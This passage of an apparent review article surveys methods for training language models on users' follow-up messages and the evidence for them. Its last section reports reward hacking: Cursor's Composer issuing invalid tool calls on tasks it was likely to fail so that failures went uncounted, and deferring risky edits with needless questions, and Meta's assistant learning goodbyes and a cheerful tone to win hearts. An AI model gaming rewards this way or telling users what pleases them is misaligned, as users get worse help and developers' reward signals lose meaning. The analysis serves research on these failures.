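People often describe the goal of training as maximising a reward r(x, y) that the user has in mind and nobody else can observe. Kleine Buening and colleagues show how SDPO relates to this goal under two assumptions that they call idealised. The first is that users tend to write the next message that is most rewarding to them:

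p(o | x, y) ∝ p(o | x) × exp( r(x, y, o) )

p(o | x) is the probability of the message before anyone knows the response, and r(x, y, o) is the reward when that message follows it. The second assumption is that the hindsight model behaves as if it applied Bayes' rule:

π(y | x, o) ∝ π(y | x) × p(o | x, y)

Dividing the hindsight model's probability for the whole response by the policy's then gives p(o | x, y) / p(o | x). By the first assumption, this equals exp(r(x, y, o)) / Z(x, y), where Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible messages add up to 1. Taking logs and averaging over the messages the user might send gives the proposition:

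E[ log( π(y | x, o) / π(y | x) ) ] = r(x, y) − log Z(x, y)

Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that SDPO can be seen as implicitly maximising the user's reward. But Z depends on the response y, so the response with the highest value on the right-hand side needn't be the one with the highest reward. For example, if a response were equally rewarding whatever the user wrote next, log Z would equal r and the difference would be zero, however good the response was.

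The second assumption also gives the wrong result for the water example. "I said YES or NO only" is a much more likely reply to "YES, water is wet" than to "YES". A model that applied Bayes' rule would assign the long answer a higher probability after the complaint than before it, and training would reinforce that answer. SDPO avoids this because it prompts the model to use the message as guidance for a new answer rather than to infer the old one. The proposition is therefore weak support for the method, and the experiments matter much more.

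### Results on real conversations

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B twice, each time on about 14,000 conversations, once with curated conversations and once with uncurated ones. The curated conversations came from WildFeedback, whose detector had selected them because they contained feedback. The training used the logged messages but not GPT-4o's improved answers. The uncurated conversations were a random sample of WildChat. Hard prompts and creative writing are two parts of the Arena-Hard test, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge.

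| Qwen3-8B | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Hard prompts | Creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 62.5 |
| Curated conversations | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 63.3 |
| Uncurated conversations | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 14.0 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest, especially without curation, and the smallest differences may be noise. Results for other models varied. The smaller Qwen3-4B's score rose from 37.9 to 46.1 on AlpacaEval but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on hard prompts, and two versions of Olmo3-7B gained about a point on AlpacaEval. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that weaker models get a less stable signal because they are worse at interpreting the follow-up message.

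The improvement can't have come from copying the logged responses. When Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B only to imitate the responses in the same curated conversations, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. Many of those responses came from older models, and users had often complained about them. With SDPO, the model improved by learning what was wrong with those same responses.

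A further control could have paired each response with another user's follow-up message, much as FACA's developers shifted the reactions by one segment. Without it, we can't tell how much of the gain depends on what users said. Li and colleagues also got the opposite result when they compared this method with SLIFT. They used different data and may have spent less effort tuning a rival method, but the disagreement is a reason not to rely on a gain of one or two points.

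### Follow-up messages about something else

Peng and colleagues found that most follow-up messages in WildChat don't express any feedback. If every new request shifted the policy slightly in an arbitrary direction, those shifts could easily obscure the effect of the useful messages.

Kleine Buening and colleagues checked whether this happens by looking at the advantages in a set of example conversations. In one, the assistant wrote a friendly email and the user then asked, "What is 27*4?" The advantages were close to zero throughout the email, so the policy would hardly change. In another, the user asked for a formal, professional rewrite, and informal words such as "Hey", "Quick" and "Just" got large negative advantages.

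This is a strength of the method, because nobody has to sort the messages first. But hand-picked examples can't show how often it holds across 50,000 triples. A change of topic also sometimes produced slightly positive advantages, as if the user had mildly approved of the response. So the tenant's moving on to the text for the neighbour could slightly reinforce the email that said Sunday.

### Adapting to one user

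Kleine Buening and colleagues also used simulated users to test whether SDPO could adapt a model to one person. In the first test, Qwen3-4B summarised posts for a user who wanted concise, casual and beginner-friendly answers. The trained model beat the original in more than 85 percent of comparisons after 50 interactions, and in more than 95 percent after 200. This result matched or beat that of the original model when its prompt included the user's preferences. When the user switched to the opposite preferences after 250 interactions, the model reversed what it had learned.

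In a second test, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences in turn, with 500 interactions for each. They included a dislike of emojis and empty praise. The model kept the earlier preferences as it learned the later ones.

These results show that the updates can change a model's style quickly and in the intended direction, but the test conditions were favourable. A language model played each simulated user from a fixed profile, and the same model then judged the results using that profile. Real people are less consistent and often say nothing about style.

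### OpenClaw-RL: a score for every reaction and a hint for some

SDPO gives the hindsight model the whole follow-up message, even when the user has added a new task to a correction. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) first uses a judge model to extract the correction. The system trains the model behind OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, while people are using it.

The judge scores each response +1, 0 or −1 based on the user's next message or, when the assistant has used a tool, the tool's output. If the judge decides that the message also shows how the response should have been different, it writes a hint of one to three sentences, such as "Give the day as Monday and keep the email short." Without a hint, only the score affects training.

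The system adds the hint h to the user's request and compares the token probabilities with and without it, as SDPO does with the raw message. In the simplest version, the combined advantage of a token is

A_i = r + log [ π(y_i | x, h, y_<i) / π(y_i | x, y_<i) ]

where r is the score. Wang and colleagues argue that the two parts complement each other. Scores are available even for a bare "no" or a repeated request, but they contain little information. Hints are rarer and much more specific.

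The sum can penalise correct words. If the judge gives "YES, water is wet" a score of −1 and the hint produces the same invented probabilities as before, the comma gets −3.30 and "YES" gets −0.90, even though "YES" is correct and the hint alone would have slightly reinforced it.

The judge's instructions are also questionable. They state that "A change request IS negative feedback", which would be wrong for a user who asks for a second version of a good story. They count moving on as a positive sign, so the wrong-day email would get +1. The judge is given only the response and what came next, without the user's original request, so it can't check whether a complaint is justified.

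### What combining them achieved

All of Wang and colleagues' results for personal assistants come from simulated users. In the first version of the paper, one simulated student used OpenClaw for maths homework and didn't want the answers to look AI-generated. A simulated teacher used it to mark the homework and wanted specific, friendly comments. The language model that played the users also scored how well the assistant's first attempts suited them, and the score before training was 0.17.

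| Training | After 8 updates | After 16 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Hints only | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Both | 0.76 | 0.81 |

Hints took longer to work because only some messages contained a correction. Scores alone barely helped. A revised version of the paper instead measures how many sessions the assistant needs to adapt when three simulated users train it at once. It needed an average of 10.3 sessions with both methods, 14.1 with scores alone and 29.7 with hints alone. The combination did best in both versions, but hints alone did better than scores alone in the first version and worse in the revised one. How much each contributes therefore seems to depend on the setting and the details of the training.

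The revised version also chooses hints differently. The judge writes several, and the system picks the one that leaves the teacher's most likely tokens closest to the student's. It also limits the difference in log probability for each token, so that a few tokens can't dominate an update. In another experiment, where the reward didn't penalise length, responses grew steadily longer without this limit. By the end, half were being cut off, compared with a fifth with the limit.

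The simulated teacher asked the assistant for friendly comments on homework. Before training, the assistant's comment on one piece was "Correct answer: 189 hours." Afterwards, it wrote several paragraphs of praise with emojis for the same kind of answer. A real teacher might have told it to stop before the praise became this long.

Related work on agents supports condensing what the teacher sees. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) reports that showing the teacher a complete successful attempt can leave a model worse than it was before training, because the teacher rewards copying that attempt over making the right decision at each turn. It proposes condensing what happened later into feedback on a single turn. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) applies the hindsight approach to the recorded consequences of an agent's actions, so the feedback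 doesn't have to come from a person.

### What each method needs

| Method | What it makes from the follow-up message | What it needs besides the policy | Users in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildFeedback | A summary of preferences and a better response | A stronger model | Real |
| RLHI | A rewrite, or a persona for scoring responses | A reward model, and a language model to sort messages | Real, but simulated for maths |
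| SDPO | A new probability for each token | Nothing, if the log is uncurated | Real for general training, simulated for personalisation |
| OpenClaw-RL | A score and sometimes a hint | A judge model | Simulated for personal assistants |

WildFeedback's small models can write their own responses, but GPT-4o still has to find the complaints, summarise them and check the pairs. This makes the results harder to interpret, because GPT-4o may be able to write a better email whether or not the tenant complains, and a policy that imitates it will improve either way. The method suits a developer who has a strong model available and wants to train a smaller one, but it offers less to a company that wants to improve its best model.

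In RLHI, the policy itself generates the rewrites, but a reward model selects which ones to keep. If that reward model favors long answers, as reward models usually do, it may reject the short email the tenant asked for. OpenClaw-RL's judge doesn't have to be stronger than the policy. Wang and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter judge, the same size as the policy, and got similar results with one twice that size.

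SDPO has the fewest requirements and is the easiest to run on private conversations, because no other model has to read them. But it can teach a model only what that model can already do once it has the user's follow-up message. If the policy can't solve a maths problem even after the user says that step 3 is wrong, its hindsight version can't identify which tokens to prefer, whereas a stronger teacher model could supply the correct step.

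The benchmark scores can't show which method is best, because the experiments used different models and different data. For example, RLHI scored 77.9 on AlpacaEval and SDPO scored 51.9, but using RLHI's reward model without any information about the user gave 77.0.

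## Whether follow-up messages help a model improve

Training on the content of follow-up messages makes sense only if they contain something the model wouldn't have worked out by trying again. For example, if a tenant complains that a draft email is too long and gives the wrong day, but a newer model would get both right from the first request alone, that model has little to learn from the complaints.

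In 2025, Liu and colleagues found that users' complaints often made new answers worse. Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied in September 2026 that complaints do help, and that automatic judges fail to detect the improvement.

### Rewriting rejected answers

Liu and colleagues used their detector to find responses that seemed to have drawn a complaint, 1,000 in each of the two public logs. GPT-4o-mini, which is stronger than most of the models in the logs, then generated two new versions of each response. It generated a fresh answer from the user's request alone and a rewrite from the request, the rejected response and the complaint.

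An open reward model scored every version twice, once as an answer to the request alone and once as an answer to the request plus the complaint. The table shows how often the first version in each comparison scored higher.

| Comparison | LMSYS, request only | LMSYS, with complaint | WildChat, request only | WildChat, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh answer against rejected response | 86% | 81% | 90% | 89% |
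| Rewrite against rejected response | 61% | 89% | 46% | 84% |
| Rewrite against fresh answer | 19% | 48% | 9% | 44% |

The rewrites scored much higher when the reward model was also given the complaint, which shows that they addressed it. Even then, they didn't score higher than fresh answers.

The 19 and 9 percent figures are weak evidence against using complaints. A rewrite gives the user something they asked for only later, so it will often look worse as an answer to the first request. The 48 and 44 percent figures are harder to discount, since the reward model's input included the complaint.

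### Training on the rewrites

Liu and colleagues then trained two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate GPT-4o-mini's answers, using 20,000 conversations for each kind of training data. They tested the trained models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-part questions written by people, and on 500 questions from WildBench, which has longer, harder requests from real users. GPT-4 scored the answers, and the trained models' scores are averages of five training runs.

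| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| LMSYS, fresh answers to random requests | 6.37 | 6.02 | 28.9 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS, fresh answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.53 | 5.87 | 28.7 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS, rewrites | 6.68 | 5.86 | 24.5 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, fresh answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
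| WildChat, fresh answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| WildChat, rewrites | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Training on the rewrites gave the best MT-Bench score in three of four cases and the worst WildBench score in all four. Mistral improved a great deal on WildBench whichever responses it was trained on, but less with the rewrites than with fresh answers. Training on the rewrites lowered Vicuna's WildBench score.

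The biggest gap is for Mistral on WildChat data, and most of it comes from the rewriting. Using requests that drew complaints instead of random requests lowered the WildBench score by 4.5 points, and using rewrites instead of fresh answers lowered it by another 19.9.

Training only on whether feedback was positive or negative did not help. When Liu and colleagues used KTO to train the models to favour responses that drew praise and avoid those that drew complaints, Vicuna's score hardly changed on MT-Bench and fell to between 21 and 24 on WildBench.

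Liu and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why the results differ between the benchmarks. Learning from specific failures may help with easy questions but not hard ones. Alternatively, WildBench requests may already state clearly what the user wants, in which case a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes will follow the instructions less closely.

The second explanation fits how the training data was built. The user's complaint was used to rewrite the response but was left out of the training prompt. If someone asked for a pasta recipe and later said it should be vegan, the model learned to give a vegan recipe in answer to a pasta request that didn't mention vegan food.

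Developers could keep the complaint in the training prompt instead. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of training with written feedback, reports that early studies trained on the revised answer alone, while later ones kept the critique so that the model could learn how to use it to correct an answer. The survey warns that models trained this way may learn to follow critiques that are wrong. This training would also do less to teach the model to write a short email without being asked, which is what the tenant would have liked in the first place.

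### What else differed between the two versions

GPT-4o-mini saw both the complaint and the rejected response when it wrote a rewrite, while a fresh answer was written without either. The rejected response came from a weaker model, and seeing it may have made the rewrite more like that model's work.

*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found an extreme version of this in small models that operate software tools. After a failed command and its error message appeared in the transcript, all six models became more likely to write that exact command again. They did so in 19 percent of cases, compared with none before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the command in the transcript, not from the error message. GPT-4o-mini may be less prone to this when it rewrites prose, but the experiment can't rule out the effect.

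Many of the messages counted as complaints may also not have been complaints, since Liu and colleagues' detector often mislabelled other messages as negative. If the tenant's next message was "now a text to my neighbour", a rewrite of the email that took it into account would have been worse because the message wasn't feedback on the email.

A third difference should have favoured the rewrites. GPT-4o-mini received the latest request without the earlier conversation, so a fresh answer to "Make it shorter" had nothing to shorten, while a rewrite could use the rejected response. But the reward model didn't receive the earlier conversation either, so it may not have scored the fresh answers lower for this.

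### Repairing planted errors

Don-Yehiya and colleagues wanted cases in which they knew what a successful repair would be, so they created the errors themselves. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 hard questions, on subjects such as software, maths and logic puzzles, and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash make four damaged copies of each:

- one with a cause and its effect swapped
- one without an essential detail, such as the condition that stops a database command from deleting every account
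- one with a wrong name, number or software library
- one with a logical condition reversed

For each error, Gemini also wrote a short, casual complaint explaining how to fix it. People checked 64 of the damaged answers and judged 92 percent of them clearly wrong.

A large model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a small one, Qwen3-8B, then tried to repair the damaged answers. Each made an uninformed repair from the conversation and the damaged answer, and an informed repair with the complaint added. This isolates the complaint's effect better than comparing rewrites with fresh answers, because both repairs started from the damaged answer.

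Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,000 responses that real users had complained about. They used a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to check whether each repair fixed the problem.

| Errors | Model | Uninformed repair worked | Informed repair worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | Large | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted | Small | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaints | Large | 70% | 89% |
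| Real complaints | Small | 26% | 53% |

An appendix to the paper gives 49.2 and 80.8 percent for the small model on planted errors, but the gap is wide either way.

Complaints helped more when they were more detailed. According to the appendix, the small model repaired 49 percent of planted errors without the user's help, about 60 percent when the user said only that the answer was wrong, 66 percent when the user pointed to the problem, and 81 percent when the user gave the fix. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) found a similar benefit from detail in translating ordinary language into formal specifications. Four models did 9.6 to 26.5 points better with specific feedback than when they were only told to try again.

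Even when the complaint included the fix, the small model failed about a fifth of the time. *Feedback Friction* similarly reports that models struggle to make full use of feedback, even when its source has nearly complete correct answers.

### The judge's choice

Don-Yehiya and colleagues next had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare the two repairs side by side, without showing it the complaint. Of the large model's repairs, Gemini preferred the uninformed one more often, by 38 to 27 percent on planted errors and 55 to 33 percent on real complaints, with the rest ties.

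This preference isn't necessarily a mistake, because often both repairs worked and the uninformed one may have been better in other ways. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore picked out the cases in which only the informed repair worked.

| Errors | Model | Cases | Judge chose the informed repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | Large | 205 | 54.6% |
| Planted | Small | 574 | 80.9% |
| Real complaints | Large | 215 | 34% |
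| Real complaints | Small | 274 | 54% |

These errors are common enough to change the overall result. If the judge had chosen the informed repair in all 215 real cases for the large model, informed repairs would have won about 47 to 42 percent instead of losing 33 to 55.

### Why a judge might miss a repair

A model repairing an answer without help first has to find the error, and a judge has to find the same error to choose correctly between the repaired answer and the original. If the judge and the model have similar knowledge, both are likely to miss it.

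The judge then has to decide on other grounds, such as style. This favors the uninformed repair, because a model that finds no error in an answer can still improve its style. Don-Yehiya and colleagues classified the changes and found more content corrections in informed repairs and more style changes in uninformed ones.

Suppose a model drafts an email telling a landlord that a broken heater must be fixed within 14 days, and the tenant objects that the legal limit is 7. If the model lacks this legal information, it may keep the 14-day limit and improve the layout instead. A judge that also lacks the information can't determine which number is right, and may rate the revised email higher because it looks better.

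Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested this by having Gemini 3 Flash choose between the small model's repairs in cases where only the repair made with the user's complaint had worked. Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly 87.7 percent of the time when it could fix the error without seeing the complaint, and 72.2 percent when it had needed the complaint. Qwen3-8B judged its own repairs correctly 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 80.8 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

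This supports the explanation, although errors that are hard to repair may be hard in every respect. But the explanation can't be complete. When Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the damaged answers with the originals, it preferred the original at least 96.6 percent of the time for every kind of error. On average, it failed to do so in fewer than 2 percent of cases, which would be about 30 out of 2,000. Yet it failed to choose the informed repair in 93 of the 205 cases for the large model, so it must have missed many errors that it could detect when the two answers were otherwise identical.

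The judge's preference for repairs made without the user's complaint seems to be partly due to polish. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took failed repairs that had been made without the complaint and had the large model revise them again, once with the complaint and once without, so both versions had already had one round of general improvement. The judge still preferred the version without the complaint by 57 to 29 percent. In the 123 cases where only the revision made with the complaint succeeded, the judge chose it 34 percent of the time.

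But the bias isn't universal. In a smaller test where OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B made the repairs, the judge chose the informed repair in 95.2 percent of the cases where only that repair had worked.

### A judge that lacks information

A judge sometimes misses an error because it doesn't have the evidence. For example, if the tenant's 7-day limit comes from a lease that nobody pasted into the chat, even an expert lawyer couldn't tell from the two emails which number is right.

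Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, separated the two problems by giving three judges the same texts with and without the source material. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. On one benchmark of factual errors, where guessing would score 0.5, the judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it, so the worst judge with the source beat the best one without it. Kumar and colleagues work for a company, Hosho, but used public benchmarks.

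A user's complaint can supply some of the missing information. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the complaint, it could identify which repairs had worked, at least for planted errors, where its judgments agreed well with people's. Their paper is titled *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, but their evidence better supports the claim that LLMs did not detect the signal without being told.

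Showing the judge the complaint may lead it to reward obedience to a user who is wrong. Kumar and colleagues found that a plausible but wrong document raised the number of false alarms per correct answer from 12.4 to 20.9. A confident, mistaken complaint could mislead a judge in much the same way.

### How far the reply succeeds

The results on planted errors show that accurate complaints help models repair answers. They are less informative about ordinary users because the model that planted each error also wrote the complaint, which meant every complaint correctly identified a real fault.

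Kumar and colleagues found that wrong feedback hurt a model's revisions much more than correct feedback helped. The model's original answers satisfied 84 percent of the checkable instructions in the requests. When it revised them using feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the instructions, the figure fell to 70 percent. Simply asking it to revise raised the figure to 87 percent, and giving it a correct list of the failures raised it only slightly further, to 90 percent.

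For real complaints, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had no independent record of what was wrong with the response. They counted a repair as successful if it addressed the complaint, which favours repairs made with access to the complaint. For example, if a tenant wrongly insists that a limit is 7 days, an informed repair that changes the correct 14 days to 7 counts as a success. The gains of 19 and 27 points therefore partly measure whether a model does what the user says.

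The check was also unreliable on this data. Human annotators reviewed 63 of its verdicts on real complaints, and agreement was weak, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted errors. The finding that the judge chose the informed repair in only 34 or 54 percent of real cases depends on the check's verdicts. Where the check was wrong that only the informed repair had worked, the judge may have been right to choose the other one. The 54.6 percent for planted errors is less dramatic but better evidence of bias.

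The real complaints were also filtered to the 47.9 percent that Gemini 3 Flash had judged relevant to everyone with the same question. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, trained on everything their detector found, including feedback about vegan recipes.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train a model. They expect their findings to hold in training, but training on an answer that is better for one user doesn't guarantee a better model. The pasta recipe, revised using the user's follow-up, can be exactly what that user wanted and still be a bad training example.

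### Where the two studies conflict

The two studies' findings are mostly compatible. Complaints can help a model repair an answer, while training on those repairs makes the model worse at answering other people. A reward model can also underrate informed answers in a log where many of the complaints are useless.

Liu and colleagues attribute the disappointing results to noisy feedback, whereas Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute them to the evaluation.

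Judge bias is a good explanation for the reward model's 19 percent, since the model wasn't given the complaint. It is a weaker explanation for the 48 percent, although a reward model may lack the knowledge to recognise a correction even when it is given the complaint.

This explanation also doesn't fit the training results well. GPT-4 judged both benchmarks with the same prompt, and the rewrites mostly raised one score and always lowered the other. A general bias against models trained on feedback would have lowered both. Don-Yehiya and colleagues could answer that WildBench's questions are harder, so GPT-4 would miss more of the improvements there and judge more often by style. That is possible, but it wouldn't explain why Mistral lost 20 points unless the style of its answers also got considerably worse.

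Tests that don't rely on a judge's taste are more useful here. A program scores IFEval, so judge bias can't explain the results. Li and colleagues' models did worse on it after training on whole follow-up messages and better with SLIFT, which separates requirements from optional wishes. These results support Liu and colleagues' suggestion that learning unspoken wishes can make a model worse at following stated ones, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues' view that the feedback contains something useful. However, Kleine Buening and colleagues reported small IFEval gains from self-distillation on unsorted messages.

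### Other training experiments

Liu and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply yet, and nobody seems to have directly replicated either study. Jin and colleagues ran the closest training experiment, which compared rewrites made with and without the user's feedback. Feedback helped on real users' requests, but it hardly changed the length-adjusted AlpacaEval score and added only 1.2 points on Arena-Hard. Without the length adjustment, the AlpacaEval gap was 7.5 points, so much of that advantage probably came from longer answers.

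These small gains are better than the losses on WildBench. Jin and colleagues' filtering, personas or preference pairs could explain the difference, and they report that training a model only to imitate the rewrites did worse. Their version without feedback also lacked the earlier answer, so it has the same flaw as Liu and colleagues' fresh answers.

*Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split in an experiment where no stronger model wrote the answers. Qwen3-8B revised its own responses according to a simulated user's feedback, then was trained to imitate the revisions. Its score rose from 72.4 to 75.0 on short requests that needed short answers, but fell from 74.4 to 70.0 on short requests that needed long answers. The pattern didn't hold for another model, phi-4, whose score fell most on long inputs with short answers.

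Their method, UNO, is more selective. It groups similar requests and has the model predict what users would want changed. If the users' actual feedback is close to the prediction, UNO trains the model on the revisions and keeps the result only if an LLM judge prefers it. If the feedback is far from the prediction, UNO trains a separate critic that suggests changes to the model's draft each time it answers. With UNO, Qwen3-8B scored 76.3 on the short answers and 77.1 on the long ones. Some of this may come from the second attempt the critic allows, but a version without the critic did almost as well, at 75.8 and 76.4.

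Wang and colleagues describe a "Signal-or-Noise Dilemma" behind this design. Feedback that differs greatly from the model's predictions may contain valuable information the model lacks, or it may be noise, and the model can't distinguish the two. This is a problem for one of Don-Yehiya and colleagues' more speculative arguments, that the judge's failure to recognise informed repairs may itself be evidence that users supply knowledge the model lacks. A judge would also fail to recognise the value of a repair if the complaint behind it was mistaken and the repair had no value.

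### An experiment that could settle it

The two studies varied different things, as the table shows.

| | Complaint hidden | Complaint shown |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected response hidden | Fresh answer | Fresh answer that allows for the complaint |
| Rejected response shown | Uninformed repair | Informed repair |

Liu and colleagues compared the top-left cell with the bottom-right cell, which differ in two ways. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared the two cells in the bottom row, but only as repairs.

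A better experiment would train the same model on each of the four kinds of answer for the same set of real requests. A fifth version could use a complaint from another user's conversation, to test whether the complaint's content matters or only the prompt to revise. People would first sort the complaints by whether they are correct and whether they apply to most users.

The test should use new requests from other people, with answers that a program or an expert can check. An LLM judge could score the same answers for comparison. Peng and colleagues' reward model, trained on users' reactions, is also worth including because it did particularly well on a test of correctness. They suggest this is because users tend to reject long answers that are wrong.

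If Don-Yehiya and colleagues are right about evaluation, the model trained on informed repairs will get more answers right than the one trained on uninformed repairs, even where the LLM judge prefers the second model. Liu and colleagues could also be right about unspoken wishes, in which case the model trained on informed repairs will break more of the stated instructions. That increase should shrink when the training data includes only complaints that apply to most users.

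## What goes wrong when models are trained on user reactions

Suppose a tenant asks whether they can stop paying rent until the landlord fixes the heater. The assistant says yes, and the tenant, sincerely pleased, writes "Great, thanks!" A month later the landlord starts eviction proceedings, because the local law doesn't allow tenants to withhold rent.

The tenant couldn't check the law and learned of the error only after the conversation ended. Other users want something that harms them, such as agreement with a bad decision, and thank the assistant for it.

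In a log, reactions like these are misleading evidence about a few responses. Training on them is worse because it teaches the model to produce whatever gets good reactions. Suppose 80 percent of tenants say thanks for a confident "yes" and 50 percent for "probably not, check with a tenants' association". A model rewarded for thanks will learn to say yes, even if tenants lose their homes by relying on that answer. This is called reward hacking, which means that the model earns more reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

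Most of the published cases involve ratings, such as hearts and thumbs-up, rather than follow-up messages. A score based on thanks has many of the same weaknesses, so these cases are still relevant, but they don't show how often training on follow-up messages goes wrong.

### Love reactions and early goodbyes

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of Meta's AI assistant on love reactions, which are hearts that users can add to a response. They call the hearts implicit feedback, although hearts are ratings. About one response in 1,000 gets a heart. They chose hearts over thumbs-up partly because hearts better predicted whether a new user would still be using the assistant in the second week.

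A reward model was trained on a million logged responses to predict whether a user would give a response a heart, based on up to ten turns of the conversation. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the reward model's average score on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts in live tests.

The team then trained Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, with this reward model and two others, one for helpfulness and one for safety. They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and tried three weights for hearts. In a live test, they randomly assigned each user to one of the three resulting versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts. The table shows the results of this test and the versions' scores on fixed sets of prompts.

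| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Both versions trained on hearts also ended about half as many responses with a question such as "How can I help you further?", probably because people often give a heart as they close a conversation. In the training data, responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average response to get a heart. When one user greeted the assistant partway through a conversation, it replied that it had been nice chatting. When another typed gibberish, the version with the highest weight on hearts repeatedly said goodbye.

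The goodbyes are the most visible symptom, but they explain little of the gain in hearts. If saying "bye" doubles a response's chance of getting a heart, raising the share of responses that say it from 0.72 to 2.8 percent would raise the rate of hearts by only about 2 percent. Most of the 28 percent gain probably came from a more cheerful tone, which Han and colleagues found with a sentiment classifier and by reading responses. Response length hardly changed.

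A warmer tone may be a real improvement for people who want company, and the largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, but it does little for a tenant with a legal question. Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at distinguishing true responses from false ones. Hearts rose from about 100 per 100,000 responses to 128, which is also a small gain in absolute terms.

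The reported loss of helpfulness is 4 percent for the lower weight and 16 percent for the higher one. These percentages mean little, because a reward model's scores have no natural zero. By the usual formula for reward models, a deficit of 0.25 points means that a rater would prefer the new response to the old one about 44 percent of the time, which is a noticeable but not drastic loss.

### Limiting one score with another

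Each of the three reward models scored responses to its own set of prompts, so responses to the prompts used for hearts got no helpfulness score that could penalize a needless goodbye. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding a predicted heart only when the helpfulness score is also high, but they didn't test this. Under that rule, a goodbye could still be rewarded in reply to "That's all, thanks" but not in reply to a greeting.

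This constraint is stricter than giving reactions a small weight, as FACA does to keep the task outcome more important. With a small weight, a response can still make up for being slightly less helpful by being much more pleasing. The constraint prevents this as long as the helpfulness score is accurate.

A second reward model can also help detect problems. Version 12 of Meta's model for AI characters disappointed users. Nie and colleagues' reward model trained on users' conversations scored it above the previous version unusually often, but the one trained on internal testers' conversations did so only 43.7 percent of the time. The team now treats a large gap between these win rates as a warning and tries to keep a new version's win rate below 65 percent.

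### How Cursor's coding model avoided bad scores

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a system that uses follow-up messages along with other user behaviour. Their company, Cursor, makes a code editor in which the Composer model writes and edits code. Cursor releases a version of Composer, collects billions of tokens from its use, converts users' responses into rewards and updates the model. If the new version passes a set of tests, Cursor releases it and repeats the process.

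Unlike models trained on the public logs, Composer learns almost entirely from reactions to its own recent responses, because a cycle takes about five hours.

In a live test of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they identify dissatisfaction or how uncertain these figures are.

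Cursor also reports two ways Composer exploited the reward. In the first, Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, which are the commands Composer issues to read files or run programs. A failure therefore didn't count against Composer if it came with an invalid call, and Composer learned to produce one on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and scoring them as negative.

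In the second case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so code it hadn't written couldn't lower the reward. Some of these questions would have been useful, but the reward never began to discourage asking, and without a correction the rate of edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function.

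Training on user reactions can teach a model to ask unnecessary questions. Suppose an edit earns +1 if the user keeps it and −1 if they reject it, while a question earns 0. An edit with a 40 percent chance of being kept earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, so a question scores better even when the request was clear.

Meta's model learned to ask too few questions because questions that got no heart reaction counted as negative examples in its training data. Cursor's model learned to ask too many because asking let it avoid a penalty. Developers therefore have to decide for themselves how valuable a question is, because the user's reaction doesn't determine that.

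Both of Cursor's main measures could also improve without the model getting better. If the model attempts only easy edits, more of them will survive, and if it asks users questions, they will answer instead of complaining. It is therefore important to track how many edits the model attempts, as Cursor does.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking easier to catch, because people trying to get work done object to failures that a benchmark might miss, which makes each hack something like a bug report. This argument is convincing for code that doesn't run or edits that never arrive, but much less so for the tenant's legal question, where the user was happy with the mistake.

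### OpenAI's withdrawn update

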